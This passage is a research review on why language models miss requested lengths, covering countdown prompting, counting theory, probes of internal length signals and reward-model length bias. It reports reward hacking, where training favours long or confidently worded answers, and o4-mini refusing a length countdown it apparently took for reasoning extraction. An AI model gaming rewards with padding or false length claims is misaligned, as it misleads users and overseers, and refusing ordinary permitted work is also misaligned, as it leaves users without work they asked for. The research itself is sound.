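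On MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied requests with length limits, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's exact hits from 9.7% to 74.9% but lowered its quality score from 4.84 to 4.06. (The paper's abstract reports over 95% with quality preserved, which its results table contradicts.) When the model first wrote a free draft and then revised it with the countdown, quality recovered to 5.33 and exact hits were still at 66.9%. With the reasoning model o4-mini, exact hits rose from 41.6% to 51.2%, but the average miss grew from 4% of the target to 48%, because the model sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. The researchers suspect that the countdown looked like an attempt to extract its hidden reasoning.

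In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) had models number each word of a draft and then rewrite the same words as a normal paragraph. This helped four of the six models they tried. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed the target length by 8.8% on average, more than a third less than with the best plain prompt. All the texts were summaries of one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, so it is unclear how far the result extends. The model can also make a mistake when it turns the numbered draft into the final paragraph. In one of the paper's examples, a 100-word summary came out at 99 words.

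### What theory says about counting

People count by repeatedly adding one, and each step needs the result of the previous step. A transformer processes all its input tokens at the same time, through a fixed number of layers. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) concludes that a network with *N* layers can carry out at most *N* steps in sequence, so if it counts by adding one, there is a limit to how high it can count in a single pass.

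*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) explains that written steps get round this limit because each pass can start from the last number the model wrote. A countdown from 300 spreads the work over hundreds of passes, each requiring only one subtraction. In principle, a model can count perfectly this way, but it can still make mistakes. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a small Google model, to count step by step, and it invented extra items or falsely claimed to have run a program.

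A network might also count all at once instead of one token at a time. Yehudai and colleagues worked out when this is possible for a related task, counting how often a particular token occurs in a text. A transformer represents each token as a list of *d* numbers. If *d* is at least *m*, the number of different tokens in the vocabulary, each token can have its own place in the list. Averaging the lists over the whole text then gives each token's share of the text, from which the network can work out the exact count. If *d* < *m*, tokens have to share places and their counts interfere. Once *m* is at least 2*d*, there are texts of length *n* for which this method's error is at least proportional to √*n*.

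Another method avoids the interference by using an attention head that attends only to copies of the token being counted. If there are *c* copies, each gets 1/*c* of the attention, and a later part of the network has to turn 1/*c* back into *c*. To do that accurately, that part must grow in proportion to the length of the text. Exact counting is therefore possible but hard to learn, which is consistent with the researchers' experiments, where small transformers trained to count in sequences of 50 tokens failed badly on longer ones.

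There is no general proof that transformers can't count. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that they can recognise any property of a text that combines polynomial inequalities in how often each token occurs. "Exactly 300" is a simple case, since it means at least 300 and at most 300. The proof shows that suitable network settings exist, but not that ordinary training would find them.

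The results also apply only loosely to length instructions. The number of tokens a model has written depends on its position in the text, not on how often any one token has occurred. Yehudai and colleagues note that knowing the length of the sequence may make counting easier. Token targets should therefore be easier than word targets, but they were much harder for Llama, so the network did not turn whatever information it has about position into a usable count.

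*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes counting failures largely to the design of current models. That is plausible for exact counts made in a single pass, but it doesn't explain why a model asked for 300 words would write 450. A rough estimate would be enough to prevent such a miss, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) points out that the limits on exact counting don't rule out rough estimates.

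### Does the counter measure or remind?

A counter that inserts "212 words" after a sentence tells the model its word count, but also reminds it about length. Any regular reminder might have improved the model's performance. Xiao and colleagues did not test this, for example by repeating the target without a count or by inserting a false count.

A comparison by Yuan and colleagues partly separates the effect of an accurate word count from the effect of being reminded about length. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer questions with markers in the text giving the number of words so far. In one version software counted the words, and in the other the model wrote the markers itself. Both versions mention length at regular intervals, so both should work if reminders are what matter. With software counting, answers missed the target length by an average of 1.5% to 5.5%, depending on the spacing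 of the markers. When the model counted for itself, the average miss was 16% to 35%. A method with no markers missed by 8.7%, although it had the advantage of keeping the best of several answers. The accuracy of the count clearly matters, and inaccurate markers may be worse than having no markers.

A further test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supports the same conclusion. The model missed the target length by an average of 15.7% when markers gave the number of words written so far, and by 27.9% when they gave the number remaining. The words-remaining markers helped less even though they are a more direct reminder of the target.

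Even so, an accurate count is not enough. With the counter running, Qwen3-8B came within 10 words of its target only 47.5% of the time. Some misses are to be expected, because the counter updates only at the ends of sentences and a long last sentence can easily overshoot. But when Xiao and colleagues added a single worked example to the prompt, the share within 10 words fell to 17.3%, and the average miss rose from 21 words to 51. The count was just as accurate as before, but the model used it differently.

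Poor counting also doesn't explain why a request's wording matters so much in very short answers. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* reports that an "avoid" wording also lowered compliance with an instruction to use a given keyword exactly once, which takes hardly any counting.

A model that gives a wrong answer to "how long is this text?" may still have a measure of length that it failed to report. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces failures on a simple counting task to the way information travels through the network, not to a missing count. Xiao and colleagues' estimation test cannot distinguish a model with that fault from one that cannot count at all.

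## The view that models track length internally but cannot report or rely on it

Researchers can examine a model's internal computations, rather than its answer, to test whether it has a measure of length that it fails to report. If they find an accurate one, a model that writes 450 words when asked for 300 may lack only a way to use it.

For every token, each layer of a transformer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many texts, record the activations, and fit a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that predicts a known quantity such as the number of tokens so far. They then test the formula on texts they didn't use to fit it. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain information about the quantity, but not that the model uses that information.

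### Counts that never reach the answer

The clearest cases of a model failing to use a count come from tasks where it counts items in the prompt. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* tested five small Llama and Qwen models on lists such as "apple" repeated ten times. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, yet for lists of 3 to 15 words, probes could read the number of words almost perfectly from nearly every layer. One block of calculations near the end of the network pushed "8" ahead of the other numbers, and switching that block off changed the answer. Just before that block, however, the leading number was 12, so the block was not simply overriding a correct answer.

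*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern for letters. The models tested, with up to nine billion parameters, did little better than chance when asked how often a letter occurs in a word. Probes found the letter counts in the early and middle layers, but parts of the last layers lowered the score of the correct number.

Dai and Fan looked inside six larger open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, as they counted identical items. Within the range that each model could count, the early layers gave the exact number 69% to 96% of the time. Beyond that range, no layer gave the exact number, but in five of the six models the signal in the early layers still rose with the true count, at 30% to 50% of its rate within the range. In the last layer, the signal fell as the count rose. On long lists, therefore, the internal count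 in these models became less precise, and the later layers failed to pass on what remained of it.

Dai and Fan also altered the signal that their probe had found. When they altered it at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the answer stayed the same almost everywhere. The answer did change in three of the six models when they altered the signal at all the list items, from the middle layers onward. A probe can evidently find a count where the model does not use it, so the strongest evidence comes from changing the activations and observing what the model writes.

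### Where to break a line

Models also have to measure text as they write it, for example when they continue a document with lines of a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, determines where to end such a line. The model has to infer the width from the earlier lines.

In the paper's main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". If the next word is "tin", it fits, because the line grows to 46 characters. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would grow to 51, and the model has to start a new one. The model receives tokens, which carry no label giving their length in characters, so it has to work out all of these numbers. It does so in four steps:

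1. Attention heads in the first layers estimate how many characters the current line has. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average length of a token, and adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.
2. Other heads estimate the width of the earlier lines in a similar way.
3. A further set of heads compares the two numbers and estimates how many characters remain.
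4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to write, and raise the probability of a line break if the word won't fit.

The comparison in the third step depends on how the model stores the numbers. The activations for the counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve in six dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct within a much smaller range than a straight line would need. It also allows a head to rotate the curve of character counts to line up with the curve of line widths, shifted by a few characters, so that the head responds most when the line is nearly full. One head alone cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different shifts can.

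The researchers confirmed that the model uses these activations. Removing the six dimensions made it much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other predictions. Replacing the activations for 42 characters with those for other counts changed whether the model continued the line or broke it. When the researchers inserted "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the next one.

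So a language model can measure its position, compare it with a limit and act on the result without writing down a number. But the measure is approximate and the distances are short. A probe for the exact character count was typically off by about five characters, or one short word, and the longest lines had 150 characters, or about 25 words. The count also restarts at each line break, so it can't give the length of an essay. Models also get far more practice at line breaks than at stopping after 300 words, because fixed-width text is common in training data.

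### Counting down to a requested length

Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts with a length instruction, such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'", and looked for where the model stores the requested length.

The researchers used patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Suppose one prompt asks for 8 words and another for 12, and the two answers begin with the same seven words. The researchers stop the 12-word answer after the seventh word and replace the activations at "-word", the token right after the number in the 12-word prompt, with those from the 8-word prompt. If these activations carry the requested length, the model should now end the sentence with the eighth word, "telescope".

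Patching did make the final word much more likely, but only when the researchers copied activations from between about the 4th and the 18th layer. After the 18th, it had almost no effect. The model must therefore have read the length from that token by then. The three attention heads whose output grows towards the end of the sentence are in the 18th layer, and they look back at this token while the model writes. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third right at the end. (The researchers chose these heads by the size of their output, and not by switching them off.)

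The same heads also count down to unstated lengths. The researchers showed the model two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and replaced the activations at the closing marks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length. The activations for position and target length formed curves that lined up just as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which a different company made. In ordinary text, the heads signalled an approaching end in examples that the researchers picked by hand, including tweets, haiku and table cells.

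This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot measure what they write. Llama, which almost always hit targets below 11 words, had an internal signal that depended on the requested number. Llama's errors grew with higher targets, as they would if the countdown became less precise over longer distances. However, the researchers did not check whether the signal weakened in sentences that missed the target.

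The countdown may also help explain why wording mattered so much for the very short answers in the WISE test. A model can count down only if the number in the request reaches the heads that do the counting, and unusual wording might prevent this. This is a guess, because WISE did not test Llama-3.1-70B or examine the internals of any model.

Writing a 300-word answer is different from Llama's task. Llama had to end each sentence with a given word, so it only had to time that word. In a longer answer, the model has to continue past many points where it could stop, and the request doesn't specify which sentence should be last.

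### Estimates of a whole answer

For longer texts, the evidence comes mostly from probes that predict how long an answer will be. *How Much is Left?* used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. One probe predicted the total length of the answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Another predicted how many tokens were left from the activations at each token of the answer.

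Whether an error of 40 tokens is large depends on how much the answers vary in length, so the researchers compared the probes with a baseline that always guesses the median. On ordinary questions, the first probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's. The table gives average errors in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Total length, median guess | Total length, probe | Tokens left, median guess | Tokens left, probe |
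|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up to a given number | 150.2 | 29.7 | 117.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down from a given number | 150.2 | 5.3 | 117.8 | 4.4 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 58.7 | 42.3 | 70.2 | 36.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 166.3 | 115.3 | 151.2 | 109.9 |
| Multiple choice with reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 204.2 | 117.2 | 172.5 | 123.6 |
| Long reasoning (OpenThoughts-1k) | 212.2 | 141.7 | 187.8 | 131.5 |
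| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 57.9 | 44.2 | 61.1 | 50.1 |

The probe does far better on the two counting tasks, because the number in the prompt fixes the length of the answer. The improvement on the other tasks is modest. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, since a model can give answers of different lengths to the same question. When Llama answered each school maths problem ten times, the lengths varied by 30 to 35 tokens on average, so a probe that sees only the prompt could not have predicted them much more closely than that.

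The researchers also predicted answer length from the prompt's words and length, without using activations. On school maths, this gave about half of the probe's improvement. Much of what the probe picks up may therefore be the kind of question, since some questions need longer answers. The other half of the improvement suggests that the activations contain information beyond this.

The estimate also changes as the model writes. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and task, a fresh reading at each token was more accurate than counting down from the first estimate. In Qwen3-4B's answers to school maths problems, the estimate jumped by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", which often comes before a correction. The researchers point out that the probe might be responding only to the word itself.

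They then tested whether steering along the direction they had found can affect length. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model writes, which pushes them in a chosen direction. Steering Llama-3.1-8B one way along the probe's direction reduced its average answer from 227 tokens to 155, and steering it the other way raised the average to 283. This worked well at only one of the three layers they tried. They did not compare the effect with a push in a random direction, which might also change the length. The result also does not show that the model uses this signal when it is not being steered.

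There is better evidence of how an internal length signal can affect the reasoning a model does before it answers. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the number of reasoning tokens from activations recorded before the reasoning began, with correlations above 0.8 across several models. They then subtracted the average activations for easy maths problems from those for harder ones and steered along the difference. This lengthened or shortened the reasoning by changing the score of the token that ends it, but the final answer stayed the same length. The signal for reasoning length is therefore separate from whatever sets the length of the answer, which may be one reason why more reasoning did not stop Gemini 3.8 Flash from exceeding a 3,000-word cap. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*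 (2025) describes related work in which researchers read a model's progress through its reasoning from its activations and shifted it.

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, traced length to hidden units, the individual numbers within a model's activations. They had Llama, Phi and Qwen models shorten single sentences, and trained probes to predict how many tokens the model had written so far. Most predictions from the second layer's attention output were almost perfect. No single unit held the whole count. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the best of 5,120 units accounted for 14% of the variation when the prompt said how many tokens to delete, and 38% when it also gave the original sentence's length and the number of tokens to keep. More detailed length instructions thus seem to make some units track position more closely.

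Multiplying the most informative units by a negative number made the summaries longer, in one example increasing the length from 7 words to 19. Multiplying them by a positive number tended to shorten the summaries, but without fine-tuning it did so only with the more detailed prompt. Changing units that carried no length information had no effect. Without fine-tuning, the method worked only in two Llama-2 models from 2023. Newer models, which use a more efficient form of attention, had to be fine-tuned on the task before scaling these units controlled length, so the finding may have little bearing on current models.

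DiffusionGemma is a kind of language model that has to settle its length early. It fills in a whole block of text over several steps, rather than writing from left to right, and marks the unused positions at the end as padding. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats the probability of padding at each position as the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to have ended by then. These probabilities give an expected length before the model has settled on the words. The early estimate still predicted the final length well when the researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for. Because the estimate is part of the model's output, researchers can read it without a probe.

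### What this means for promises

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared a probe's predictions of response length with the model's own. They trained small networks as probes on the model's activations at the end of everyday prompts, none of which asked for a particular length. The probes' predictions closely followed the true lengths for chat models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but were less accurate for versions of the same models from before assistant training.

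The researchers then asked the chat models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens before giving it. The estimates correlated only weakly with the true lengths. Models without assistant training did worse, with a correlation near zero, even though their prompts included examples with correct lengths. Unfamiliarity with tokens as a unit can't explain these results, because the researchers compared only the order of the lengths. A model that consistently estimated words instead of tokens would still have given higher estimates for its longer answers.

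The comparison favours the probe, which learned from many answers of known length, while the chat models had no such practice. Asking for an estimate could also change the answer, and the researchers compared each estimate with an answer from a separate run without that request. Even so, the gap was large. Models also misjudge the length of finished texts, so the problem is not limited to prediction.

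A model that begins a reply with "Sure, here are 300 words" can copy that number from the request. Its activations may also contain an estimate of the coming answer's length, and that estimate could be about 450 words. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the estimate has little influence on what a model says about its length. The promise would then be wrong but not a lie, because the model could not reliably report the more accurate estimate.

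It also follows that a user learns little by asking a model whether it will keep to a length, though training might change that. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models fine-tuned to predict that same behaviour. This suggests that a model can learn to use information about itself that outsiders lack, although the work did not concern length.

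None of these experiments examined a model's internal length estimate while the model was agreeing to a length it then failed to meet. To do that, researchers would have to ask for, say, 300 words, read the estimate as the model writes its acknowledgement, and see whether the estimate predicts the overrun. They could then check whether the wording of the acknowledgement changes when the estimate is far from the target.

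### The length requested and the length to come

Most of these probes predict the length of the answer the model went on to write, rather than the length requested. The probes that Zhang and colleagues ran on their LARFT models do too. If a model is about to write 450 words in response to a request for 300, a perfect probe of this kind will output 450. This shows that the model is heading for 450 words, but not that anything in the model has detected that this exceeds the request.

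Models may use different signals to track a length fixed by the prompt and a length the prompt leaves open. In *How Much is Left?*, only the counting tasks had a length fixed by the prompt. Probes trained on those tasks did not beat the median guess on ordinary questions in any of 22 attempts. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat it on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 attempts, so there is some overlap. The failures may also reflect the narrow range of text in the counting tasks, where every answer is a list of numbers.

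The other weakness is precision. Before Llama-3.1-8B began an answer to a competition maths problem, the probe's estimate was off by 115 tokens on average. That is accurate enough to reveal, in many cases, that an answer would run to 450 words instead of 300, a difference of about 200 tokens, but too rough for stopping at exactly 300 words. The precise signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B cover about 25 words at most. Models might have equally good signals for longer texts, but these experiments did not test for them.

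The evidence therefore rules out a general inability to measure length, but it doesn't explain why long answers miss their targets. A model may lose track of its position, or it may keep track and keep writing anyway. Dunefsky and colleagues' countdown heads offer a way to tell which. Suppose Llama writes 28 words when asked for 24. If the heads peak near the 24th word, the model had a correct signal and failed to act on it. If they peak near the 28th, the countdown was wrong. The published plots don't show which happened, because they give each position as a fraction of the sentence the model actually wrote.

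## The view that training rewards long answers

A model that keeps track of the length of its answer may still exceed a length limit if its training favoured long answers. According to this view, people who compare two answers tend to choose the longer one, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher, and the assistant learns to write more.

Researchers have good evidence for each of these steps, but most of it concerns how much a model writes when the prompt doesn't specify a length. Far fewer studies have tested whether the same bias makes a model exceed a stated limit.

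### How a small preference becomes a long answer

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into the chance of winning a comparison. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the chance that a rater chooses A is

P(A beats B) = e^*r*(A) ÷ (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. To train the reward model, developers adjust it until the formula makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters choose the longer answer more than half the time, giving longer answers higher scores improves the fit, whatever the raters' reasons were.

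Suppose a user asks for 100 words and the reward model adds 0.2 points for every extra 100 words. A 250-word answer then scores 0.3 points higher than an equally good 100-word answer, and the formula gives it a 57% chance of winning. The reward model could deduct points for breaking the limit, but the longer answer would keep an advantage unless the deduction was at least 0.3. With a deduction of 0.1, it would still win 55% of the time.

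Training can amplify even a 57% chance. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the ideal result of such training, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a β of 0.04, at which a lead of 0.3 points multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^7.5, or about 1,800. Tripling the penalty reduces the factor to about 12. Real training may not reach this ideal, and the points in the example are invented, but a small difference in scores can produce a large change in behaviour.

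The raters' tendency to choose longer answers is also slight. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the comparisons. Length may still become a strong cue because it is easy to detect and produce. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reducing people's many reasons to a single score favours surface features such as length, and that training then amplifies these features because they are easier for the model to produce than better reasoning.

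Part of the preference for length is legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some users ask for detail. Even a perfect reward model would therefore show some correlation between length and score.

### The experiments of 2023

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length alone. They used supervised fine-tuned models based on Llama-7B, a small Meta model, and trained a reward model for each of three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, compared by human raters), Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, with preferences generated by a model). They then trained the assistant against each reward model.

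| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, rewards within a group hardly rose. Only 2% of the gain came from improvements other than length, though this figure is shaky because the lengths before and after training barely overlapped. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%, so most of the gain still came from longer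 answers.

The last row of the table comes from a more direct test. The researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|.

The formula's target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Training on this formula produced about as many wins as training on the learned rewards. The judges were OpenAI models, which may have a length bias of their own, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length apparently also made the answers more descriptive.

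Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop answers from getting longer by strengthening the drift penalty, leaving long answers out of training, rescaling the rewards and subtracting points for length. Whenever training worked, the answers still ended up longer than at the start. Subtracting points for length made training fail on two of the three datasets.

Removing comparisons from the preference data until longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On Stack, this eliminated the correlation between length and reward. The trained model's answers were shorter than the starting model's (148 tokens against 203) and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

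The reward models seem to have learned to favor length from a minority of easy comparisons. On most pairs, their scores for the two answers stayed close throughout training. When the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in cases where the rater had chosen the shorter one.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also found a strong correlation between length and reward in 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" comparisons. These findings established length bias as a problem, but the models were small and are now old, and none of the tests included a length instruction.

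### Correcting the judges

Length bias also affects leaderboards on which one model judges the answers of others. AlpacaEval, for example, has a judge compare each model's answers with a reference model's, and a model can raise its ranking by writing longer answers. The length-controlled version, released in 2024, fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length. It then sets that difference to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

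*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports that this correction raised AlpacaEval's agreement with the Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most. DatologyAI sells data curation and uses the result to argue for concise training data, but the figures come from the researchers who developed the correction.

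The correction makes the ranking fairer, but it changes how models write only if developers use the corrected scores to choose between versions. It also doesn't check whether answers follow length instructions. If a user asks for 100 words and one of two answers has 250, the extra length is a fault, but a correction for length would remove it from the comparison.

### Reward models in 2026

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models, and some have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming more correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct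 answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the expanded version.

All five models showed a length bias, but not in the same direction. The oldest, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer when that answer was much longer. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often after it had been expanded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers.

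Preference training can still make assistants write more, even if reward models now penalise long answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning turned off, on requests from the Arena. Their reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested. The table gives the results on two sets of everyday requests, with lengths in tokens.

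| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Length | AlpacaEval score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled rewards | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
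| Qwen3-8B, rescaled rewards | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The version trained with rescaled rewards scored 92.8 at nearly the original length, so a higher score didn't require the added length. For Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, ordinary training made the answers 2.7 times as long and lowered the score.

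The two studies may be compatible, because they involve different kinds of extra text. Fein and colleagues padded maths answers that were already complete. A model answering everyday requests can add examples, warnings and further suggestions, which a reward model may reward as useful even if it penalises padding. This is a guess, since neither study compared the two kinds of text. Either way, a test on a fixed set of answers can't guarantee that an assistant trained on the same reward model will keep its answers short.

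### Ways to remove the bias

The rescaling that Li and colleagues used divides each reward by an amount that grows with length:

new reward = reward ÷ (1 + 0.33 × length ÷ average length).

The average covers several answers that the model writes to the same request. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one twice as long keeps 60%, and one half as long keeps 86%. The more common method subtracts a fixed amount per token, so a useless answer can gain points by being short. When Li and colleagues tried this, answers shrank quickly and quality collapsed. With division of the reward, an answer that earns almost no reward gains almost nothing from being short.

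This method controls the default length but doesn't account for the length a user asked for. If every answer to a 100-word request has about 250 words, the average is about 250, and a 250-word answer receives only the ordinary reduction.

Other methods change the reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged its activations separately for long and short versions of the same correct answers, took the difference between the averages as a "length direction", and removed that direction before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap in score between long and short answers without lowering accuracy. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction to the request, since some questions need longer answers than others.

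*Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead changes how much each of 74,508 comparisons counts in training. The method tends to give less weight to comparisons in which the chosen answer was much longer. Length correlated more strongly with the weights than any other surface feature examined. But the correlation was −0.228, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights, so most of what the method adjusts is something other than length.

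Length is one of several surface features that can raise a reward model's score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks. A reward model biased towards both length and exclamation marks would favour an answer that opens with "Sure!" and then runs too long.

Removing one of these biases can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used, but subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each token. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the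 penalty caused the change. They repeated each setting four times with different random seeds.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the model's ability to exploit both length and confident wording for reward. When length is penalized, training pushes the model further toward confident wording, which they call reward bias substitution. If the added confidence extends to acknowledgements such as "here are exactly 300 words", a length penalty might produce shorter answers with more false claims about length. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this.

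They also prove that developers can't detect such a substitution by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer. Such a test can show that the score no longer depends on length, but it doesn't cover the new answers that an assistant will write after training on the corrected reward. Developers instead have to train an assistant, or at least use the reward model to select among an assistant's answers, and then measure several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published correction methods, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

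### Writing more when unsure

A rival explanation, known as verbosity compensation, is that models write more when they are uncertain of the answer. They may repeat the question, hedge, or list several possible answers to raise the chance of including the right one. If this explanation is correct, models should exceed length limits most often on questions they get wrong, whereas length bias should lengthen answers to easy and hard questions alike.

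Preference training probably doesn't cause the extra length that comes from uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, five reward models picked those answers 22.6% less often on average. A model trained on such rewards should learn to hedge less. In Lamparth and colleagues' results, answers shortened by a penalty were also more confident and less often correct. This fits with some long answers reflecting uncertainty, but the penalty may equally have removed reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer.

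Uncertainty is a plausible cause of long answers to factual questions, but it explains little about long creative writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking made its beach story longer than requested, even though the task had no correct answer to be unsure of.

Models can also learn to write long answers by default from the examples in their training data, without any reward model, so long answers are weak evidence of a biased reward. DatologyAI trained small models to answer questions about images, using data selected partly for concise, correct answers. Its four-billion-parameter model wrote about 30 tokens per answer and was right 69.1% of the time. Qwen3.5-4B, which writes out its reasoning, used 1,284 tokens per answer and was right 70.4% of the time.

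### From a long default to a broken limit

A model can write long answers by default and still follow length instructions, as GPT-6 Astra did with its planning briefs. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, asking for 20 to 45 words removed most of the critiques' default length, bringing the models' averages down to between 37 and 97 words.

The answers that still missed the requested length were generally too long, as length bias predicts. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* reports that requests for small cuts failed, which also fits. But a model that counts imprecisely might also fail to make a small cut, so these results don't show that a reward for length caused the misses.

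In the example with a 100-word limit, whether training favours the longer answer depends on how many points the reward model deducts for exceeding the limit. If it deducts a full point, the longer answer still scores lower, even with a bonus of 0.3 for extra length. If it deducts nothing, training will favour the longer answer even though the user asked for a short one.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They trained six reward models, based on Qwen and Llama models with up to eight billion parameters, on human comparisons from the public OpenAssistant dataset. Before testing length limits, they checked whether the request affected the reward models' choices at all. They replaced each request with the words "empty prompt" or an unrelated request, and had the models compare the same two answers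 again. The models picked the same answer as before in 85% to 92% of cases. Their choices also matched those of the human raters about as often as with the real request, which was between 56% and 65% of the time.

For the main test, the researchers had GPT-4o write two answers with similar content but different lengths. They then added a length limit that only one answer met, such as "Answer the following instruction using 150 words or less." All six reward models picked the answer that met the limit about half the time, no better than guessing.

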